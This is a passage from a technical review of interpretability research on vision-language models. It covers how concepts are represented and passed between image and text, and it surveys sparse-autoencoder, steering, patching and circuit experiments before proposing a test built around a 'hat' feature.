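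Neither result shows much about processing inside a network, because these embeddings are the encoders' final outputs. Removing features there tests only which features the comparison of image and text depends on. Dhimoïla and colleagues also ran their tests on SAE reconstructions, and they leave open whether the same structure exists in models that generate text or use attention between modalities.

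### One concept with two directions

Both groups used one dictionary for images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, instead trained a separate SAE for each modality and compared the directions for the same concept. For each of 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in a photo collection, they chose the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, a cosine similarity of only 0.489.

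Some of this distance could come from noise in SAE training. To check, Lee and colleagues retrained the SAEs with different seeds and compared pairs of features that tended to be active together. The average distance was about 0.17 between two image SAEs or two text SAEs, and 0.56 between an image SAE and a text SAE. Restricting the comparison to the most stable 5% of features in each modality lowered the image-text distance to about 0.27. The difference between modalities therefore seems real, but 0.56 probably overstates it for the features that SAEs recover most reliably.

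If the two directions differ, an SAE that only has to reconstruct its input does best by learning them as two features. Lee and colleagues prove this for very sparse data and a large enough dictionary. This could also explain the single-modality features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found, since two features could represent the same concept.

They also prove what a reward for similar codes does in the simplest case, with one concept whose image and text directions have a positive cosine c. If the weight of the reward exceeds

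2(1 − c)/(1 + c)

the best SAE replaces both directions with their average, and its squared error rises from zero to (1 − c)/2 of the concept's squared size in each modality. With c = 0.489, the threshold is 0.69 and the error is 26%. A bimodal feature can therefore be the product of a training goal that merges two directions, even though the concept itself is shared.

This does not refute the results of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who used a very small weight and saw little change in reconstruction. In Lee and colleagues' test on CLIP, adding the reward raised the reconstruction error only from 0.090 to 0.091. The reward also did little to unite the modalities. In an ordinary shared SAE, the same feature identified an object in both images and text for 16 of the 65 kinds of object, and the reward raised this to 18. Training separate SAEs and then pairing features that are active together produced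 matches for 29, still fewer than half.

### Directions inside generative models

A direction derived from text can affect how a model processes images even when it differs from the direction derived from images. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived directions for six emotions from stories and from images in three vision-language models. Story and image directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. But adding a story direction to the image tokens of a face in Qwen3-VL raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.77, almost as much as the 4.96 from an image direction. Random directions of the same length had little effect.

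Two directions with a low cosine can have equal effects if they share the component that affects later layers. For example, (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87) have a cosine of 0.25, but a unit that depends only on the first coordinate responds equally to both. The same steering result could also come from separate units, as in the example with u and v. Distinguishing these explanations requires intervening on the later units as well.

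Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that generate both images and text with the same weights. They computed each steering vector as the average difference between paired examples, such as happy and sad sentences or happy and sad images, and applied it in the other modality. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the transferred vectors achieved on average 84% of the steering performance of vectors computed in the target modality on images, and 74% on text. Emotion transferred well in both directions, size transferred much better from text to images than the reverse, and left versus right hardly transferred.

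These models also have a modality gap. In UniAR's middle layers, the mean state for happy images was over ten times as far from the mean state for happy sentences as from the mean state for sad images. The happy-minus-sad directions for images and sentences nevertheless had a cosine similarity of 0.47. A constant offset can therefore separate image and sentence states widely, even though changing a concept moves both in partly similar directions.

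Successful transfer shows that a direction found in one modality can affect output in the other, but not that the network normally passes information between them, because the experimenter computes the vector from one modality and inserts it into the other. The evidence that knowledge transfers between modalities is also weaker. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) changed facts stored in models of this kind. The edits succeeded in up to about 92% of tests on text output, but the best accuracy on directly generated images was 18.5%. In the other direction, *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) found that models could only partly use knowledge from image-generation training to answer questions in text.

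### What removing one direction misses

When a concept has two directions, removing only one can miss half of the concept. Suppose an eye in an image produces the state φ and an eye in a sentence produces ψ. Both are unit vectors, and their cosine is 0.489, the average that Lee and colleagues found. Suppose also that later layers measure images along φ and text along ψ. The table shows how much of the signal for "eye" each edit leaves.

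| Edit | Left on images | Left on text |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate an image feature whose code is zero on text | 0% | 100% |
| Remove everything along φ | 0% | 76% |
| Remove everything along the average of φ and ψ | 26% | 26% |
| Remove everything along both φ and ψ | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who ablates the image feature would find a large effect on images and none on text, and might wrongly conclude that the model uses "eye" only when it processes images. Removing the whole φ direction doesn't prevent this mistake, because three-quarters of the text signal survives. Ablating a bimodal feature that has learned the average direction affects both modalities but leaves a quarter of the signal in each. If the model can still answer correctly with that quarter, the concept will seem unnecessary in both.

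Xing and colleagues found a similar shortfall within images. Removing a single emotion direction from the image tokens of faces lowered Qwen3-VL's emotion-recognition accuracy from 99.3% to 94.6% on average. Removing the five-dimensional space spanned by all six directions lowered it to 81.4%, while removing a random space of the same size left it at 98.8%. Taken alone, the single-direction result would greatly understate how much recognition depends on these directions, though even the larger removal left most of the ability intact.

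For a concept that images and text share, the corresponding test removes the image direction, then the text direction, then both, and compares each edit's effects on images and text with those of random edits of the same size. The researcher first has to work out which image and text features represent the same concept. Activity on matching images and captions can suggest a pair, but Lee and colleagues' pairing agreed with the features chosen from object labels for only 29 of 65 kinds of object. If removing a pair has no effect on text, the text direction may be the wrong one.

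## Interventions that test cross-modal processing

Ablating a bimodal feature, such as one for hats, can make a vision-language model worse at questions about photographs and at questions about sentences. This result is a common argument for cross-modal processing, but several other explanations also fit it.

### Rival explanations

The edit may simply damage the model. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, checked for this in Gemma 3. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, to rank the patches of a photograph by their importance for a word in the answer. Zeroing the top patches made words in captions less probable. When the question was "What is 20 + 30?" and the photograph was irrelevant, zeroing them changed almost nothing, so removing patches does not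 harm every answer. But this is a lenient control, because the model doesn't need any part of the image to add two numbers. A harder test would be to ask a different question about the same photograph, such as whether the man in it is sitting.

The feature may also help the model produce the word "hat", as the "say smile" feature does in Claude. Ablating it would then interfere with the answer "hat" whether the evidence came from a photograph or a sentence. If the question itself contains the word "hat", the feature is also active there, and ablating it at every token removes part of the model's representation of the question.

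A third possibility is that separate later units read the feature in the two modalities, like u and v in the earlier example.

Finally, the model may answer from a language prior (what is usually true), which can hide a loss of visual information. If ablation removes "yellow" from a photograph of a banana, the model can still answer "yellow" when asked the banana's color. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) measures the prior by removing the image or replacing it with uniform grey. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026), removing the photographs lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 98% to 10% for naming objects and from 85% to 26% for spatial relations, so the prior explains little of its success on those tasks.

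A model's prior knowledge of an object matters more when it conflicts with the image. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 preferred the pictured colour to the usual one in only 58% of cases. Yet in every model, probes could read the pictured colour from early layers about equally well whether or not the model then answered correctly.

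### Matched tasks and their circuits

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known direct comparison of image and text processing. It uses five tasks, each with an image version and a text version: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. Both versions of a task contain the same information and question.

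They then looked for the circuit behind each version in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A component was an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one token position. After estimating every component's effect with gradients, they kept the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness above 80%. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared components by the number in either circuit, and corrected for chance:

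overlap = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The average overlap was 18%, which is somewhat more sharing than it may sound. Leaving aside the correction for chance, two circuits of 100 components each have this overlap if they share 31 components, because 31 is about 18% of the 169 distinct components in the two circuits combined.

Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts of the circuits. For example, they replaced the image circuit's components at the question tokens with those from the text circuit, then measured the modified circuit's faithfulness on image prompts.

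| Token positions | Overlap | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | Near zero | As low as with random components |
| The question | 12% | Nearly unchanged |
| The last token, where the answer appears | 38% | Nearly unchanged |

Low overlap between the text and image circuits is compatible with successful swaps if the components are redundant, like a and b in max(a, b). If the search picks a for text and b for images, the circuits share no components, but the swap works perfectly. A search can make this split because of small differences in the components' estimated effects, even if the model processes both modalities the same way.

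It is also unclear how high the 18% could realistically have been. Identical circuits would score 100% after the correction, but two searches on different examples of the same text task might also find different circuits. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from one example of a task to the next. Comparing circuits from two halves of the text prompts would show how much of the difference is due to modality.

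The term "swap" can also mislead, because the experimenters don't move any activations from an image run to a text run. They change only which components keep their own values. The result shows that components important for text can also support the answer to an image question. This is good evidence that the components serve a shared function at the question and answer positions, but it doesn't show that they read the same feature in both modalities.

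Nikankin and colleagues thought that the models did worse on images because image tokens come to resemble the matching text only in late layers, after the tokens that follow them have already drawn on their information. To test this, they copied the image tokens' states from a late layer back into an earlier one and ran the model again. This back-patching raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Back-patching helped text prompts less in about 79% of cases, so extra processing is unlikely to fully explain the improvement on images.

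The size of the gain is less certain, because the reported results come from the best of many pairs of layers tried. One result, a gain of 17.8 points on judging mood in Pixtral-12B, makes up about a quarter of the total gain. Gains on factual recall were at most 2.4 points. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) added a random control for factual recall in models of the LLaVA type. Back-patching closed 13% of the gap to the text-only model and random patching closed 16%, while patching the early MLP outputs that the language model uses for recall closed 35%. Late alignment may therefore explain part of the gap on some tasks, but the back-patching results give little support for that explanation on factual recall.

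### Two routes from image to answer

Information from an image can reach the answer directly, if the last token attends to the image tokens, or indirectly, if the question tokens attend to the image tokens and the last token attends to the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues tested both routes with pairs of prompts that had the same question but different images. They patched states from one run into the other at the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token.

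The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The two patching columns show how often the answer followed the patch instead of the image when the question tokens' states were replaced at every layer. The last two columns show results with attention blocked at every layer.

| Task | Answer follows question tokens, drawn shapes | Answer follows question tokens, photographs | Accuracy change in points, image to last token blocked, photographs | Accuracy change in points, image to question blocked, photographs |
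|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of one object | 0% | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Patching suggests that the model uses the direct route to name objects and the text-mediated route to judge relations. It uses the direct route to locate drawn shapes and the text-mediated route to locate objects in photographs. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object naming shifted towards the text-mediated route.

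Blocking the direct route did not make the model worse at naming objects, although patching indicates that it normally uses this route. The question tokens provide a backup. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a run with the real image, the model named the object correctly in 100% of drawings and 82% of photographs. Patching between two real images is therefore better evidence of which route the model uses than a knockout, which shows whether the model can manage without a route.

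Nooralahzadeh and colleagues appear to have reached a different conclusion. In nine models, they took the states at one intermediate layer from a run with a picture of an object in its usual colour and inserted them into a run with the object in an unusual colour. Replacing the states of all tokens switched 60% to 84% of answers to the usual colour. Replacing only those of the image tokens switched 51% to 84%, and only those of the text tokens 0% to 2%. They concluded that text tokens have no causal role in these answers.

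The choice of task explains much of this difference. Naming a colour is closer to naming an object than to judging a spatial relation, and Salazar and colleagues also found almost no effect from the question tokens when the task was naming objects. Both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so different models cannot be the whole explanation. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only colour questions, so a direct test would compare colour and relation questions about the same images, with the same model, prompt format and layers.

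The result also depends on which tokens' states are replaced. Replacing only the text tokens' states leaves "blue" in the image tokens, where later layers can still read it, so the text tokens could also carry the colour even though replacing them alone has no effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, replacing all states changed 82% of answers, while replacing only the image tokens' states changed 57%. In many of the cases where replacing only the image tokens left the answer unchanged, the text tokens must have held enough information to keep it at "blue". The gap between the two rates disappeared in the three larger models.

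Replacing only the last token's state at one layer changed 0% to 1% of answers. Just before the output, the last token's state completely determines the answer, so this result suggests that information about the colour had not yet reached the last token at the patched layer.

*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the redundancy between image tokens and text tokens. The experimenters degrade a photograph until the model answers wrongly, then restore the states of one set of tokens at one layer. Suppose restoring the text tokens starts to correct the answer at layer 12, and restoring the image tokens stops correcting it at layer 18. Between those layers, restoring either set is enough to recover the answer, so ablating one set alone would make it look unnecessary.

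### Where in the network the transfer happens

Blocking attention in only some layers can show where information passes from image to text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) blocked all attention from text tokens to image tokens in chosen layers. In a second intervention, layer skipping, they also left the image tokens' states unchanged through those layers. They scaled average performance on six benchmarks so that the intact model scored 1 and the model without the image scored 0.

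Skipping the first six layers left performance above 0.9 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B. Skipping about half of the network reduced it to chance. Skipping five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision. Comparing the effects of skipping layers and blocking attention helps separate the processing of image tokens from the transfer of information to the text. Between layers 6 and 12 of OneVision, blocking attention did little harm but skipping the layers did a lot, so the model must have been processing the image tokens there without yet passing much information to the text.

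On text-only tasks, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers made performance collapse. Like the failed swaps of Nikankin and colleagues, this result suggests that models process the raw input of the two modalities differently before any shared stage.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that visual information moves out of the image tokens early in LLaVA-Next. Zeroing all the image tokens after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. But a description of the wrong object can also be coherent, so this measure could miss a loss of visual information. Steering image tokens also worked less well in later layers, which is better evidence that the model had largely stopped using them.

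*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) provides a more exact measure. At each layer k, the experimenters replace the image tokens' states with those from a matched reference image and keep the text tokens' states. The more of the original answer survives, the more information the text tokens have already received. If C_k is this cumulative transfer, the contribution of layer k is

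Δ_k = C_k − C_{k−1}

For example, if C₁₀ is 0.3 and C₁₁ is 0.7, layer 11 contributes 0.4. Transfer counts as complete at the first layer where the 90% confidence interval for the image tokens' remaining effect lies between −0.05 and 0.05, provided it also does so at every later layer. This criterion is stricter than requiring only a nonsignificant effect, which can result from a small sample.

Measurements of where information sits can understate cross-modal processing. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) estimated how much of the information about the answer was available only from the text tokens, only from the image tokens, from either, or only from the two combined. In two LLaVA models, about 82% was available only from the text tokens at the last layer, and less than 2% required the combination. These figures are compatible with extensive cross-modal processing,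 because a text token that has taken "hat" from a photograph counts as text. Blocking attention from image to question also left more of the information only in the image tokens.

### Moving a concept from one modality to the other

If a model represents a concept in the same way in both modalities, a direction found in text should also work on image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-Next with two kinds of text-derived direction: the difference between the output vectors for two class names, such as "hay" and "pizza", and the difference between the model's internal states on those words. Neither steered image descriptions better than a random direction did, whereas directions from images worked well.

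More recent results are mixed. The emotion directions that Xing and colleagues derived from stories did work on images of faces. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, grouped the states of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL into thousands of local clusters and moved states towards a cluster's centre μ:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, moving image tokens towards the centres of text-dominated clusters produced output that scored 1.24 out of 2 for relevance and fluency, compared with 1.31 for image-dominated clusters. No cluster at that layer contained a substantial share of both modalities, so a concept from text can steer image tokens even where text and image states remain separate.

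This does not contradict Rajaram and colleagues. When Kachko and colleagues instead added directions derived from sentences, the score for image-dominated concepts at the same layer was only 0.09. Moving a state towards a centre is a much more drastic edit. At the highest α they tried, 0.8, only a fifth of the original state remains. They also used a plain grey image, which offered no competing content, and picked the best α for each cluster. The results are good evidence that the edited states can control the output, but weaker evidence that the model uses them when it processes ordinary photographs.

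Copying an entire state from one modality to another would probably carry over information about the source modality along with the concept. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could perfectly distinguish image tokens from text tokens before the language model had processed them. If the copied state failed to have the expected effect, this modality information could be the reason.

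Transplanting only a feature's value avoids most of this. If the concept has separate image and text directions, φ and ψ, but the same code z for both, as Lee and colleagues assume, the transplant should read the code along φ and write it along ψ:

h′_text = h_text + (z_image − z_text)ψ

If the two features have different scales, the researcher also has to convert the code. For example, if a hat raises the image feature to 6 and the text feature to 3, an image code of 6 should become a text code of 3.

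Parts of such a test have precedents. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, gave Gemma 3 a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features from a run with a picture of Earth, the output changed to concepts related to Earth. They transplanted features only between images, and they used a copy of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the result is evidence about that copy. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) transplants activations between translation prompts in different languages. If the model then outputs a word for the source prompt's concept in the target prompt's output language, the transplant has moved the concept without changing the output language.

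### An experiment for one concept

The concept "hat" is convenient for a decisive test because a hat is easy to add to or remove from a photograph, and most people could plausibly be wearing one or not.

1. **Inputs.** Collect pairs of photographs that differ only in whether a man wears a hat, and pairs of descriptions such as "A man in a hat is waiting" and "A bareheaded man is waiting". Add a plain grey image to the text prompts so that both kinds of prompt contain image tokens.
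2. **Questions.** Ask "Is the man wearing a hat?" and "Is the man's head bare?", which have opposite answers. Also ask "What is on the man's head?", to which the answer can be "hat". The control question is "Is the man sitting?" Use only pairs where the model answers every version correctly.
3. **Ablation.** Set the hat feature's code to its value in the matched run without a hat. Do this separately at the tokens with the evidence (the image or the description), at the question tokens and at the last token, and then at all of them together.
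4. **Controls.** Repeat the edits with a control feature matched for activity, edit size and damage to other tasks. Patch the whole state at the same places as a reference for the size of the effect.
5. **Transplant.** Insert the feature's value from a photograph with a hat into a text run without one, and the reverse.
6. **Readers.** Find the later components that pass on the feature's effect in image runs. Then repeat the text edit while holding those components at their values from the unedited text run.

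The word "hat" in the question activates the feature whether or not the man wears one, so setting the code to zero at the question tokens would also remove that activity. Replacing the code with its value from the run without a hat removes only what the evidence added.

The researcher should run the ablations at single layers and also at every layer from a chosen point onwards. If an edit removes information from the question tokens at only one layer, the model can retrieve it from the image again at the next. The prompts should not list possible answers unless the claim is about such prompts, because Salazar and colleagues found that a list can change the route the information takes through the model.

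The transplant is easiest to start at the question tokens and the last token, because these are the same in both modalities. At the evidence tokens, no single word corresponds to a single image patch, so the researcher has to choose a rule, such as inserting the code averaged over the patches that show the hat. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores interchange tests by the probability of the expected answer instead of counting matches. That score would also reveal a partial transfer.

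The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true. "Shared readers" means that the same later components use the feature in both modalities.

| Test | General damage | Lost answer word | Language prior | Separate readers | Shared readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the photograph | Answer changes | Answer changes | No change | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Edit image tokens, yes-or-no hat questions | More errors | No change | No change | Answer reverses | Answer reverses |
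| Same edit, question about sitting | More errors | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Edit control feature, hat questions | More errors | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Edit last token, answer should be "hat" | More errors | "Hat" less likely | No change | Depends on the route | Depends on the route |
| Transplant in both directions | No consistent change | Only the word "hat" becomes more likely | No change in image runs | Answer follows the transplant | Answer follows the transplant |
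| Edit text run with image readers held fixed | More errors | "Hat" less likely | No prediction | Edit still works | Edit stops working |

The transplant cannot show whether the two modalities have separate readers or a shared one. In the u and v example, placing the code for an eye in a text run activates v, placing it in an image run activates u, and the answer follows the transplant in both cases. A code is only a number, so a value of 6 from a photograph produces the same edit as a value of 6 from a sentence. A successful transplant shows that the later layers can use a value from the other modality, while the last test shows whether the same components do so.

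In the last test, holding the image readers fixed may leave the text effect intact even if they normally serve both modalities, because a backup takes over. The researcher should therefore also patch the image readers in the unedited text run with the values they take when the description has no hat. If this changes the answer, the image readers help process text, and the surviving effect suggests redundancy.

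### When the cross-modal claim follows

A vision-language model that answers correctly because of what a photograph shows is already doing cross-modal processing, since an image has changed its answer in words. Swapping the photograph is enough to establish this. The more specific claim is that a particular feature carries the concept from the image to the answer, and that the model uses the feature in the same way for text. That claim follows for the tested model, layers and kinds of prompt if the experiment meets these conditions:

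1. Swapping either the photograph or the description changes the answer, so the prior alone cannot produce it.
2. Editing the feature at the tokens with the evidence reverses the answer to both hat questions, and a whole-state patch at the same tokens has an effect in the same direction that is at least roughly as large.
3. The control question and the control feature show no comparable effect, with confidence intervals inside a range that the researcher fixed beforehand.
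4. Transplants in both directions change the answer as the source predicts.
5. In image runs, the edit at the image tokens changes later states at the question tokens or the last token, and patching only those changes into an unedited run reproduces the effect.
6. The same later components pass on the effect in image runs and text runs.
7. The results hold for photographs, descriptions and wordings that played no part in choosing the feature.

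An experiment that does not meet condition 5 does not show how the feature's information gets from the image to the answer. If it meets every condition except 6, the feature carries the same information in both modalities and helps answer questions about images, but separate components may read it in each modality. Nikankin and colleagues' swaps suggest that models could meet condition 6 at the question and answer positions. But the swaps did not trace an individual feature to the components that read it, so they cannot replace a test of condition 6.

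A failed transplant is harder to interpret than a successful one because it has several possible causes. The concept may have a different direction in each modality, the transplanted value may need rescaling, or the edit may have come after the last layer that reads those tokens. A researcher can check the layer and the size of the edit by first transplanting the value between two photographs and between two descriptions. If both work, but the transplant between modalities still fails after the researcher rescales the value and writes it along the receiving modality's direction, the evidence favours separate representations of the concept.
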